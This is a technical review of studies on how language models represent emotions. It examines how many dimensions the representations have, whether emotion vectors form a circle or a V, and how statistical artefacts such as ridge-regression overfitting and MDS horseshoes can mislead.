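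Reichman and colleagues then tested whether directions from synthetic English sentences carry over to human-written text. They used eight datasets in six languages, including Reddit comments, tweets, news headlines, German plays and Hindi short stories. For each emotion, they computed the cosine between its average vector in the synthetic data and its average vector in the human-written data. The mean cosines were between 0.83 and 0.94, with almost no difference between English and the other languages.

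Linear probes on the human-written text were right 39% to 47% of the time on average, but on EmoEvent, a dataset of English and Spanish tweets, four of the five models scored 11%, the rate for guessing among nine equally common labels. The Llama base model scored 55% and 50% on the same tweets.

The number of dimensions needed depends on the purpose, as one of their comparisons shows. Stress measures how badly one set of distances reproduces another, with 0 as a perfect match. For the Llama base model, restricting the activations to the 50 synthetic dimensions doubled the average stress from 0.17 to 0.35, but probe accuracy fell only from 0.42 to 0.39. The probe could therefore identify emotions almost as well from 50 dimensions as from the full activations, even though the distances were not well preserved.

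### What the other dimensions might encode

Dominance is an obvious candidate for explaining the variance outside the plane. Hollowell suggests looking for it in Gemma's PC3 but did not test this. Even if PC3 matched dominance perfectly, it would explain only 11.6% of the variance and leave 48% unexplained.

Another candidate is whatever distinguishes one family of emotions from another, such as the blame in guilt or the threat in fear. There is also evidence for such distinctions from text that Claude did not write. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) asked seven models to identify the emotion in 36,308 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, a dataset with 27 emotion labels plus neutral. Iyer and colleagues then ran k-means on the activations at the last token of the prompt, without using the labels.

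In every model, the comments split most clearly into two groups, which matched positive and negative emotion with 78% to 84% accuracy. Finer distinctions appeared with 28 clusters. Two comments shared a cluster 14% to 18% of the time if they had the same label, 5% to 6% if they had different labels from the same family, such as fear and nervousness, and about 3% if their labels came from different families. The average activations for the 28 labels had an effective rank of roughly 8 to 12. Effective rank is a count of dimensions that, like the participation ratio, gives more weight to larger components. One valence-like division can therefore dominate the clusters while the averages vary in many other directions.

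That count could be somewhat too high. Only 39 comments are labeled "grief" and 51 "pride", so the averages for those labels are noisy, and noise adds variance in directions unrelated to emotion.

The extra dimensions could also reflect the stories. In the six-model study, Hollowell fitted a linear map from one model's emotion vectors to another's using four-fifths of the emotions, then used the map to predict the vectors for the rest. The typical prediction was closer to the correct emotion's vector than to any of the other 170. The models evidently share much finer detail than valence and arousal, since words such as "afraid" and "scared" have nearly the same values of both and would be hard to tell apart by those alone.

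But all six models read the same stories, and the map worked just as well on vectors made from the token embeddings alone, which depend only on which tokens the stories contain. So the shared detail could be mostly Claude's habits of vocabulary, such as which words it uses for terror and which for dread. The extra dimensions would still have meaning, because vocabulary is part of how language expresses emotion, but a high number of dimensions is weak evidence for a rich set of emotion concepts.

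*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) examined appraisals, which are judgements about the situation behind an emotion, such as how much control a person has over it. People's appraisals of emotion concepts had about six effective dimensions, and those of language models had marginally fewer. These counts are only roughly comparable with Gemma's seven or eight, and the closeness may be a coincidence, because they depend on which appraisals the researchers ask about. Still, they give no reason to expect that two dimensions would be enough.

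### How far the word list decides the count

PCA treats every word on the list as one point, so the choice of words affects the result. Suppose a model has four emotion vectors: joy at (1, 0), sadness at (−1, 0), rage at (0, 1) and calm at (0, −1). Each axis has half the variance, and the participation ratio is 2. Adding three synonyms for joy and three for sadness, at the same points as the originals, changes the shares to 80% and 20% and lowers the ratio to 1.47, although the model has not changed.

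The 171-word list is uneven in this way. In Hollowell's grouping of Gemma's vectors, the low mood family has 32 words and the fear family has 29, while the weariness family has 4. The large number of fear words may help explain why fear marks the negative end of PC1. The list also has more unpleasant emotions than pleasant ones, with 93 of the 171 words on the negative side of PC1. Hollowell checked whether this imbalance came from Gemma by predicting each word's position from independent human ratings, which were available for 161 words. The ratings predicted that 101 of these would be on the negative side, and only 88 were, so the imbalance comes from the list.

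Short lists also limit how many dimensions can appear, because n centred vectors can vary in at most n − 1 directions. *Under Pressure* (2026) reports that two components explained 76.3% of the variance among only seven vectors from a small language model, one for each style of emotional prompt, such as threat or encouragement. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) used six emotions, with vectors from both stories and images. The last column below gives the share that two components would explain if the variance were the same in every possible direction.

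| Vectors | Number | Most dimensions possible | Share of PC1 and PC2 | Share if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in vision-language models | 6 | 5 | 55–75% | 40% |
| Emotional prompt styles | 7 | 6 | 76% | 33% |
| Emotion words in Claude | 171 | 170 | 41% | 1.2% |
| Emotion words in Gemma-2-27B | 171 | 170 | 40% | 1.2% |

With the short lists, the leading two components account for only about one and a half to two times as much variance as they would if it were spread evenly, even though the geometry appears much flatter. With the long list, used for Claude and Gemma, they account for more than 30 times the even share. The long list therefore gives better evidence both that some axes account for more variance than others and that two axes are not enough to describe the geometry.

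Short lists also make the match with human ratings less certain. In the vision-language study, the median correlation between PC1 and valence was 0.90, but individual values ranged from 0.47 to 0.98. With only six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Of 21 combinations of model and source, 14 had a valence correlation above 0.8 with at least one set of human ratings, but only four had an arousal correlation that high.

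The length of the list also explains an apparent conflict between studies. With 27 emotions, *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* found that one component tracked valence at up to 0.89 but that no single component tracked arousal better than 0.54. When Hollowell recomputed Gemma's components on random sets of 27 words, PC2 was no longer the best match for arousal in two out of three sets, and the median correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43. The information about arousal was still there, but spread over several components. Weighted sums of components matched arousal at 0.87 in the 27-emotion study and 0.89 in Gemma. Because the weights were fitted to the ratings, these results show that arousal can be recovered from the components, but not that it is a leading axis.

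The count depends on the model as well as the word list, and even more on the method. With the same list, the six Gemma models had participation ratios from 6.88 to 8.39. Hollowell also applied TwoNN, which estimates dimension from the ratio of each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours, and obtained about 4.3. Near-synonyms have a large effect on this estimate because TwoNN uses only small neighbourhoods. If "scared" is very close to "afraid" and every other word is much further away, the ratio is large and the estimate is low.

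One could directly test how much the word list affects the participation ratio by computing it on random subsets of the 171 words, from small to large. If the ratio levelled off well before 171 words, adding more words of the same kind would probably not change it much. If it kept rising, a figure such as 8.39 would depend as much on this particular list as on Gemma.

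## Whether the emotions lie on a circle

The evidence that emotion vectors form a circle is weak, and the strongest-looking result depends on how the researchers chose the plane. "Circular" can also mean three different things. The first and most modest claim is that the average activations for different emotions form a ring when plotted, like the numbers on a clock face. The second is that single activations can fall anywhere on a continuous loop, so that a point halfway between joy and excitement represents a feeling between the two. The third is that the model computes with the angle, as one does when moving a clock hand forward by three hours. The main studies of emotion vectors have tested only the first claim. Studies of weekdays and months have tested all three, and in those studies a ring of averages was poor evidence for the other two claims.

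### Rings of weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for circles. These are networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary directions that pointed roughly the same way, then plotted the part of each activation that a group accounted for. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the plot for one group showed the seven days of the week in calendar order around a circle, and the plot for another showed the same for the months. Seven points can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, and the method didn't use the calendar order, so the match is unlikely to be chance.

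They then tested whether models use the circle to answer questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They fitted a linear map from the top five principal components that sent day number α to the point

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

The intervention moved an activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. A map from five components can arrange seven points in many patterns, so it matters that the plane from the autoencoder worked nearly as well.

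This is good evidence that the plane encodes which day it is, but weaker evidence about how the model does the sum. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B has the circles but does ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation into a plain addition prompt, the model output the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never output a month. The result of the addition emerges around layer 18, but their probes found no reliable circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

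The two studies used different models, but their results are compatible, because moving a point from April to August changes the month that later layers receive, whether those layers add angles or use August's number, 8. GPT-2 is a simpler case of a circle without the matching computation. It represents the weekdays on a circle but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as random guessing would get.

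### A loop or seven separate points

Engels and colleagues noticed that the days of the week lay at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. But adding "very early" before a day shifted its activation towards the previous day, and adding "very late" shifted it towards the next. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth curve through the averages for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved activations along the curve, the model's answers went through the days in order. When they moved activations in a straight line instead, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent.

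But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the smooth transitions appear only when one steers close to the output, at layer 28. They steered the same model at layer 2 and got steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. They also tried to find something that the positions between days might represent:

- **Time of day.** Clock times moved an activation around the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large step in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.
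- **Uncertainty.** With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations moved inwards towards the centre and stayed near one of the two days instead of moving along the arc between them.
- **Ordinary text.** In web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from context that shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, the activations fell into seven clusters.

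The weekday study acknowledges that weekdays may be an unusually discrete concept. Emotions seem more continuous, since people can feel something between irritation and rage, so the weekday result doesn't settle the question for emotions. A comparable test would use passages that mix two neighbouring emotions and check whether their activations fall on the arc between the two emotions' average activations or inside it. The main emotion studies have not run this test.

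### Where a ring can come from

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle of months to the statistics of text. How often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. In a table of these frequencies, each row is the row above shifted by one place. The table's principal directions are sine and cosine waves around the year, and plotting the months on the slowest sine and cosine gives a circle. Karkada and colleagues proved this for word embeddings and found that the predictions also match large language models. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the proof to other symmetries, including the one behind the circle of fifths in music.

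So a ring of months needs no special mechanism for handling dates. An emotion circle could arise in the same way if how often two emotion words occur together depended only on the angle between them. But unlike months, emotion words aren't evenly spaced by definition. Emotions evenly spaced around a circle would give PC1 and PC2 equal shares of the variance. In Gemma-2-27B, PC1's share is about twice PC2's, so the emotions spread about 1.4 times as far along PC1 as along PC2. An unevenly spaced ring, an ellipse or a shapeless cloud could all produce that difference.

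The PCA plots for Claude and Gemma are fairer tests of a ring than plots on axes fitted to ratings. In Gemma, Hollowell found emotions in all four corners:

| | Unpleasant | Pleasant |
|---|---|---|
| **Activated** | outraged, annoyed, nervous | playful, excited, cheerful |
| **Calm** | depressed, tormented, sullen | loving, compassionate, hopeful |

This agrees fairly well with Russell's map, although it is odd to find "tormented" next to "sullen" at the calm end. However, a filled disc would also have emotions in all four corners, so only an empty middle would distinguish a ring from a disc.

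### A circle on fitted axes

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* makes the most direct claim of a circle, and it too concerns averages. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers took texts from GoEmotions that had exactly one label and averaged the last-token activations for each of 27 emotions. They then subtracted the average for neutral texts, which left one vector per emotion.
2. They had the model rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal on a scale from −1 to 1, and averaged the ratings over three versions of the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B gave joy 0.90 and 0.87, and sadness −0.80 and −0.60.
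3. They centred the vectors and kept the first k principal components, so that each emotion had k coordinates.
4. They used regression to find a weighted sum of the components that matched the valence ratings, and another for arousal.
5. They made the two resulting directions perpendicular, projected the 27 vectors onto them, and fitted a circle to the points.

The fourth step uses ridge regression, which chooses the weights β that minimise

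‖Zβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖²

Z is the table of coordinates, with one row per emotion, and y is the list of centred ratings. The first term is the total squared error. The second penalises large weights to limit overfitting, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The columns of U are the component directions, and the axis in activation space is w = Uβ, scaled to length 1.

The fifth step uses Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation, which removes from one axis its part along the other. If valence comes first, the arousal axis becomes

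w_A − (w_V·w_A) w_V

and is then scaled to length 1 again. The results for three models were:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence recovery | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Arousal recovery | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Circularity | 4.08 | 3.13 | 2.76 |
| Layer used for circularity | 5 | 6 | 24 |

Recovery is the correlation between the projections and the ratings. The values are high, but the researchers measured them on the same 27 emotions they used to fit the axes. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives k or λ, or reports a test on held-out emotions.

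The missing k matters because, with all 26 possible components and no penalty, the regression could reproduce any ratings exactly, including random ones. With k components, the expected squared correlation for random ratings is k/26, by this author's arithmetic, so about 16 to 20 components would be enough to match the reported arousal recoveries by chance. A penalty would lower the chance level by an amount that depends on λ. The valence result is more secure because PC1 alone reached 0.89 in Llama.

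A better test is on words that were not used to fit the axes. The researchers projected Llama's activations for 44,728 English words onto the two axes and compared them with human ratings. The correlation peaked at 0.71 for valence (layer 6) and 0.23 for arousal (layer 7), so the axes account for about 50% and 5% of the variation in the ratings. The valence axis therefore clearly generalises to new words, while the arousal axis barely does. The researchers point out that arousal depends on context that isolated words lack, so whole sentences might give a higher correlation.

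The arousal axis also depends on whose ratings the regression uses. When the researchers repeated the fit with human ratings, Llama's arousal recovery rose to 0.95. The old and new valence axes had a cosine above 0.90 at every layer. For arousal, the researchers report only that the cosine stayed above 0.65, so the two axes could be up to 49° apart.

### What the circularity score measures

The score behind the claim of a circle is

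circularity = mean distance from the fitted centre / standard deviation of those distances

On a perfect ring every distance from the centre is the same, so the standard deviation is zero and the score has no upper limit. The paper doesn't compare its scores with those of other shapes, so the scores for shapes below are this author's calculations. In a uniformly filled disc of radius 1, the mean distance from the centre is 2/3 and the mean squared distance is 1/2. The variance is therefore 1/2 − 4/9 = 1/18, and the standard deviation is 0.236. Dividing the mean by this gives a score of 2.8.

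| Points | Circularity |
|---|---|
| Bell-shaped cloud with no ring | 1.9 |
| Emotions in Qwen3-14B | 2.76 |
| Uniformly filled disc | 2.8 |
| Emotions in Qwen3-8B | 3.13 |
| Emotions in Llama 3.1 8B | 4.08 |
| Disc with a hole half as wide as the disc | 5.5 |

Two of the three models have scores close to that of a filled disc. Llama's score is about the same as that of a disc with a hole 36% as wide as the disc, which removes only 13% of its area.

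These comparisons are rough. With only 27 points from a filled disc, the score would typically vary by about 0.45 between samples, so the two Qwen models' scores are well within the range for a disc. Fitting the centre to the points also tends to raise the score. Picking the layer with the clearest circle would raise it too, and the paper doesn't explain why it reports layers 5, 6 and 24.

A high score doesn't prove that the emotions form a ring either, because the score doesn't depend on angles. If half the emotions were at one point and half at another, they would all be equally far from the midpoint, and the score would be infinite.

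### How much of the circle comes from the ratings

If the regression matched the ratings perfectly, the projected emotions would have the same layout as the ratings, apart from a stretch along each axis. A circle in the ratings would then reappear in the plot no matter how the vectors were originally arranged.

The paper's appendix lists Llama's 27 pairs of ratings, so we can compute their circularity without using any activations. By this author's arithmetic, it is 3.8 around their mean and about 5.7 around the centre of a circle fitted by least squares, as in the paper, compared with 4.08 for the emotion vectors. By this measure, the ratings used in the regression were already at least about as circular as the plot it produced.

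Yet the ratings don't form a full ring. Llama gave positive arousal ratings to 24 of the 27 words, zero to relief, and negative ratings only to disappointment and sadness. GoEmotions has no label for calm or tired. The ratings leave an empty arc of about 121° around the fitted centre, between sadness and relief, where the calmest states should be. That gap could also fit a V-shaped layout.

The researchers partly anticipate the objection, replying that the ratings concern emotion words while the vectors come from text passages, so the method doesn't strictly guarantee a circle. They are right that the regression could have failed to connect the two. But a regression with 27 points and an unknown number of components can succeed so easily that its success is weak evidence of a connection. The valence result on 44,728 words shows that the connection is partly real, but valence alone gives a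 line. The researchers also steered Llama at 12 angles in the plane, which tests how the axes affect the output, not whether the emotions form a ring.

### Tests that would distinguish a ring

Some of the necessary tests need only the vectors and ratings that the researchers already have:

- **Spread of angles.** Measure the angle of each emotion around the centre and report the largest gap. Two clumps would fail this test even with a very high circularity score.
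- **Order of neighbours.** Gupta and colleagues checked that the shortest closed route through the seven weekday averages visits them in calendar order. One could find the shortest route through the emotion vectors and compare it with the order of Russell's angles. Because the route uses distances in the full activation space, no choice of plane can influence it.
- **Random labels.** Shuffle the 27 pairs of ratings among the emotions and rerun everything, including the choice of layer. The shuffled ratings keep their layout but lose their connection to the right vectors. If they still produce high recovery and a similar circle, the circle comes from the fitting.
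- **Held-out emotions.** Fit the axes on 26 emotions, predict the position of the remaining one, and repeat for each emotion. This tests recovery without rewarding extra components that only fit noise.

The random-label test seems the most urgent, since it would give the chance level without anyone having to guess how k and λ interact.

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) describes a method for directly comparing proposed shapes, such as a circle, a line or separate clusters. The method computes the distances each shape would imply and measures how well the activations can reproduce them. According to the paper, scores for different shapes are often close, so a circle could rank first without being clearly better than the alternatives.

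### Training a circle into a model

Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026), in *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, approached the problem from the other side by training models to put emotions on a circle. They defined 12 evenly spaced categories based on Russell's map and added a trainable transformer block to the top of existing models. For two texts with different emotion labels, the training penalty was

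(cosine between the two texts − cos Δθ)²

where Δθ is the angle between the labels on the circle. Neighbouring emotions are 30° apart, so training pushes their cosine towards 0.87, while opposite emotions should reach −1. For comparison, they trained other versions to separate all the labels without regard to which emotions are similar.

The clustering score measures how well clusters of texts match the emotion labels, where 1 is perfect. The circle correlation compares the model's distances with distances based on the psychological circle. Each table cell gives the clustering score and then the circle correlation. The trained versions have an ordinary transformer block added.

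| Model | Before training | Trained to separate labels | Trained on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| mE5 | 0.342 / 0.574 | 0.760 / 0.317 | 0.717 / 0.757 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.495 / 0.522 | 0.756 / 0.305 | 0.643 / 0.747 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.094 / 0.217 | 0.725 / 0.358 | 0.579 / 0.728 |

Training on the circle produced a layout that people can read from a plot, and in mE5 the emotions still clustered well when Yamauchi and Aizawa reduced the embeddings to a few dimensions. It performed about as well as the other methods when there were few labels, but it was less accurate with many labels or many dimensions. If 12 labels are spaced evenly on a circle, neighboring labels are at most 30° apart, while in 11 or more dimensions all 12 can be about 95° from each other. Adding labels reduces the spacing on a circle but has little effect on it in a space with enough dimensions.

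The moderate correlations before training, 0.574 and 0.522 for the two embedding models, are no evidence for a circle over a simple split between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Yamauchi and Aizawa's distance adds a large constant whenever one emotion is positive and the other negative, so the correlation mostly reflects how well a model separates positive from negative emotions. Suppose six of the 12 labels are positive and six negative, on opposite halves of the circle. By this author's arithmetic, a model that placed all the emotions at just two points, one for each half, would have a correlation of about 0.90, while a perfect circle would have about 0.84.

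The trade-off is also a reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce a circle. Fine distinctions, such as between fear and anger, help a model predict text, and they are harder to make when all the emotions lie on one circle.

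## Curvature and the V-shaped layout

The main alternative to the circle is a V, with neutral states at the tip, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. Choi and Weber report this layout in three language models. Their maps match human ratings of valence and arousal more often than chance, but the V is less certain, because their measure of distance can make emotions that lie on a straight line appear as a V. If the layout is curved, a straight steering vector could push activations into regions that the model doesn't normally use. Researchers have shown that steering along a curve helps for concepts such as weekdays and ages, but they haven't yet shown this for emotions.

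### What a V would look like

A V would appear if strong feelings were arousing whether they were pleasant or unpleasant. In *Facial EMG sensing for monitoring affect using a wearable device*, participants rated 25 videos on scales from 1 to 9. Average arousal was 6.67 for unpleasant videos, 3.42 for neutral ones and 5.88 for pleasant ones.

The V and Russell's circle place some emotions differently. The circle has neutral at its centre, with "calm" and "tired" near the bottom. The V has neutral at the bottom and no place for calm emotions that are pleasant, such as contentment, or unpleasant, such as depression. A path around the circle from anger to joy can pass through excitement or through tiredness and calm, but a path along the V must pass through neutral.

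The human evidence for a V is mixed. The video study cites an analysis of eight datasets that found a weak but consistent V on average. In *Mexican Spanish adaptation for the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW)*, a curve explained 75% of the variation in words' arousal ratings and a straight line explained 69%. But arousal kept falling slightly among the positive words, where a V would have it rise. *Relationship Between Valence and Arousal for Subjective Experience in a Real-life Setting* found a strong straight-line relationship in the daily lives of people in supportive housing. That paper suggests that the V may be partly an effect of visual material, which six of the eight datasets used.

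The lack of calm labels in GoEmotions also matters here. Choi and Weber used that dataset and kept only the emotions that a model identified correctly at least 100 times. Relief, probably the calmest of the pleasant labels, did not reach that number in any of the three models. Removing the calm emotions from a circle leaves an arc with neutral below it, and that shape is hard to tell from a V. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* reported a circle using the same set of labels. Hollowell's plot of 171 emotions in Gemma-2-27B had "depressed" and "loving" in opposite corners at the calm end, where a strict V would have nothing.

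### From accuracies to a map

Choi and Weber gave each model Reddit comments and asked it to choose one emotion from a shuffled list. They kept the comments that the model labelled correctly and averaged the activations over all tokens at each layer. For every pair of emotions, they then trained a logistic-regression probe on 80% of the activations and tested it on the rest. They used the test accuracy as the distance between the two emotions, so a pair counted as close if the probe could not reliably tell them apart.

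To turn these distances into a map, they used classical multidimensional scaling (MDS), which works out positions from distances, much as one could draw a map of cities from a mileage chart. The method computes

B = −½ J D² J

where D² is the table of squared distances and the two multiplications by J subtract the row and column averages. If the distances come from actual points, B contains the dot products between those points, measured from their centre. The leading eigenvectors of B give the axes of greatest spread, as in PCA, and the first two axes make a flat map.

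On the maps for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, joy, love and gratitude were at the upper right; sadness, anger and disgust were at the upper left; and neutral was near the tip of the V. Choi and Weber saw this pattern in almost every Gemma layer and in all but the early Mistral layers. LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model with chat training, had a similar layout.

Rotating or flipping an MDS map doesn't change its distances, so its axes can't be compared directly with human ratings. Choi and Weber therefore used Procrustes alignment, which rotates, flips and rescales the model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible. It minimises

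‖aXR − Y‖²

where X is the model's map, Y is the human map, R is a rotation or reflection and a is a single scale factor. The score, R², is the share of variance in the human map that the fitted map accounts for. The human ratings came from ANEW, a database of English words that covers 17 of the 28 GoEmotions labels. Choi and Weber repeated the fit with shuffled emotion labels 2,000 times and counted a layer as significant if shuffled labels matched or beat its score less than 5% of the time.

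They also repeated the test with maps from UMAP, which is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours but can bend or stretch the rest of the layout.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments labelled correctly | 19.4% | 13.7% | 21.3% |
| Significant layers with MDS | 36 of 42 | 17 of 32 | 34 of 80 |
| Significant layers with UMAP | 41 of 42 | 10 of 32 | 34 of 80 |
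| Layers expected by chance | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The models clearly did better than chance, although the layers are not independent tests because neighbouring layers have similar activations. In Mistral, the results were significant in all of the last 14 layers.

But a significant match doesn't show that the emotions form a V, or even that the model represents arousal. If valence accounted for 80% of the variance in the human map, a model that placed the emotions on a straight line, in perfect order of valence, would score an R² of 0.8.

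### How a straight line can turn into a V

An accuracy can't exceed 1, so it is a poor measure of large distances. Suppose that sadness, neutral and happiness lie on a straight line, 2.56 units apart, and that the activations for each have bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible probes would have these accuracies:

| Pair | True distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness and neutral | 2.56 | 0.90 |
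| Neutral and happiness | 2.56 | 0.90 |
| Sadness and happiness | 5.12 | 0.995 |

The true distance doubles in the last row, but the accuracy rises by only about a tenth. Three points with pairwise distances of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.995 can't lie on a line. MDS places them in a V, with neutral at the tip, 0.75 below the line that joins sadness and happiness, even though the three emotions differ only in valence.

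Statisticians call this effect the horseshoe. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes studied it in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods* (2008), using 669 votes in the 2005 US House of Representatives. They measured the distance d between two members by how often the two voted differently, then converted it to 1 − exp(−d), which is close to d when d is small but can't exceed 1. MDS produced two horseshoes, one for each party.

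To explain this, Diaconis and colleagues worked out what happens to points spaced evenly along a line from 0 to 1. With these compressed distances, the first two MDS axes for a point at position x are approximately proportional to

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

The first coordinate increases along most of the line. The second rises to a peak in the middle and then falls, so plotting one against the other gives an arch. EMBL's demonstration *Horseshoes in multi-dimensional scaling* (2024) shows the same effect with 41 points on a straight line in 24 dimensions. Scaling recovers the line from exact distances, but compressed distances produce a horseshoe that bends more as the compression increases. *A Horseshoe for Multidimensional Scaling* shows that horseshoes also arise from other kinds of distance table.

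This artefact is a particular problem for emotions because it resembles arousal. It would put strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions at one end of the second axis and neutral ones at the other. People's arousal ratings follow roughly the same pattern, if the human V is real. Comparing emotions that are equally unpleasant but differ in arousal, such as sadness and fear, could help distinguish the artefact from arousal. If the second axis came only from compressed valence, it wouldn't separate them.

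The ceiling on accuracy also inflates the number of dimensions. Choi and Weber report a participation ratio of about 17 for Gemma-2-9B with only 20 emotions, while Hollowell reports 7.34 for the same model with 171. Gemma's average pairwise accuracy was above 0.9 at every layer, so most of the distances must have been nearly equal. Twenty points at equal distances from each other spread equally across 19 dimensions, which gives the highest possible ratio, 19.

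By this report's calculation, 20 emotions evenly spaced along a straight line would have a measured ratio of about 11 if the average accuracy were 0.95 and about 16 if it were 0.98, although the true ratio is 1. But the ceiling on accuracy may not fully explain the high values. Choi and Weber also found a ratio of about 17 when they used 2 × accuracy − 1 as the distance, and with that measure the line would reach only about 6 or 12 at the same accuracies. They attribute the high values to noise and to variation unrelated to emotion.

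Small test sets are one source of noise. Gemma identified "realization" correctly only 101 times, so probes for that emotion had about 40 test texts. With 40 texts, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of nearly five percentage points. Still, the distances contain some structure. In 16 of Gemma's 42 layers, the first MDS axis stood out from the second significantly more than it did when Choi and Weber shuffled the distances.

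### The repeat with cosine distance

Choi and Weber checked whether the results depend on using accuracy as the distance. They averaged the activations for each emotion and repeated the analysis with 1 minus the cosine similarity as the distance. Similar emotions again formed clusters, and the maps matched the human ratings significantly across all layers.

This is a useful check because cosine distance involves no probe and doesn't level off as accuracy does. For vectors of length 1, it equals half the squared straight-line distance, so it exaggerates large distances instead of compressing them. A V on a cosine map would therefore be much harder to dismiss as a horseshoe. In describing the repeat, though, Choi and Weber mention clusters and the Procrustes match but not a V. They state that all their main findings hold with other distances, but for cosine distance they report neither the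 participation ratio nor the tests of curvature described next. The repeat supports the match with human ratings but doesn't establish the shape of the layout.

### Measuring distance along the curve

MDS tries to preserve distances across the whole map, so it can't flatten a curved surface. *Local Multidimensional Scaling for Nonlinear Dimension Reduction, Graph Drawing and Proximity Analysis* gives the standard example of a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled into a spiral. Isomap is a method designed to unroll such shapes:

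1. It links each point to its k nearest neighbours.
2. It measures the distance between any two points along the shortest route through these links. This approximates the geodesic distance, which is the shortest distance within the curved surface.
3. It applies MDS to the route distances.

On a V, the route from sadness to happiness goes down one arm and up the other, so Isomap should straighten the V into a line.

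Choi and Weber compared Isomap and MDS using a trustworthiness score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when emotions that weren't originally neighbours become neighbours on the map. The table shows Isomap's average improvement over MDS.

| Dimensions in the map | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.099 |
| 2 | −0.001 | −0.024 |
| 4 | 0.011 | −0.011 |
| 8 | 0.022 | −0.007 |

Isomap clearly helped only when the map had one dimension, with median improvements of 0.161 and 0.127. Choi and Weber speculate that this is because Isomap unrolls the V.

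That explanation works only if the V is narrow. In a wide V, the longest axis runs from left to right, and flattening the V onto that axis already keeps the emotions in order from unpleasant to pleasant. If points are spread evenly along both arms, the longest axis runs up the middle only when the V is narrower than about 53°, and flattening then puts one arm on top of the other. The V in the three-emotion example is 67° wide, so Isomap would have nothing to correct. Choi and Weber also chose the k that gave Isomap its highest trustworthiness, while MDS has no such setting. Running both methods on shuffled distances would show how much of the improvement comes from this choice.

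They also divided the route distances by the straight-line distances. The middle 80% of the ratios ran from 1.00 to 1.80 in Gemma and from 0.80 to 1.42 in Mistral. They describe this as modest curvature in an almost flat space. But the three-emotion example gives a ratio of 1.80 / 0.995 = 1.81 without any curvature, because the route through neutral is the sum of two short distances, while the direct distance is compressed. Mistral's ratios below 1 also suggest that distortions in the distances or maps affect the result, because a route through other points shouldn't be shorter than the straight line between its ends.

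Choi and Weber write that they ran Isomap on a separability measure called d′, which they don't define. The standard d′ from signal detection theory converts accuracy back into a distance in units of noise, which would remove the ceiling. An accuracy of 0.90 becomes 2.56 and 0.995 becomes about 5.15, so the three emotions would return to a nearly straight line. But a probe with 40 test texts can't score 0.995. The nearest possible scores are 0.975, which gives a d′ of 3.92, and 1, which gives infinity. Small test sets would therefore keep some of the distortion even if they used the standard d′.

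### Stories as paths across an emotion map

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tracked emotion representations in Llama 3.1 8B as it read short synthetic stories. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate the story from 0 to 10 for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. They recorded the activations separately, with only the story as input, so the questions couldn't affect them.

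They then used UMAP to make one map from the ratings and another from the activations. To define the edges of each map, they fitted it to the 1,000 sentences with the highest ratings for each emotion, taking at most three from any story. In one story, a boy falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped there and frees them. The model's path across the map for this story starts in a positive region, moves towards the negative emotions and returns at the end.

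Bigelow and colleagues compared the two maps using the distances between the six emotions' average positions. The distances on the two maps had a correlation of 0.92, and those on the ratings map had a correlation of 0.93 with distances based on human ratings of valence and arousal. Linear probes on the activations at layer 9 predicted the model's ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

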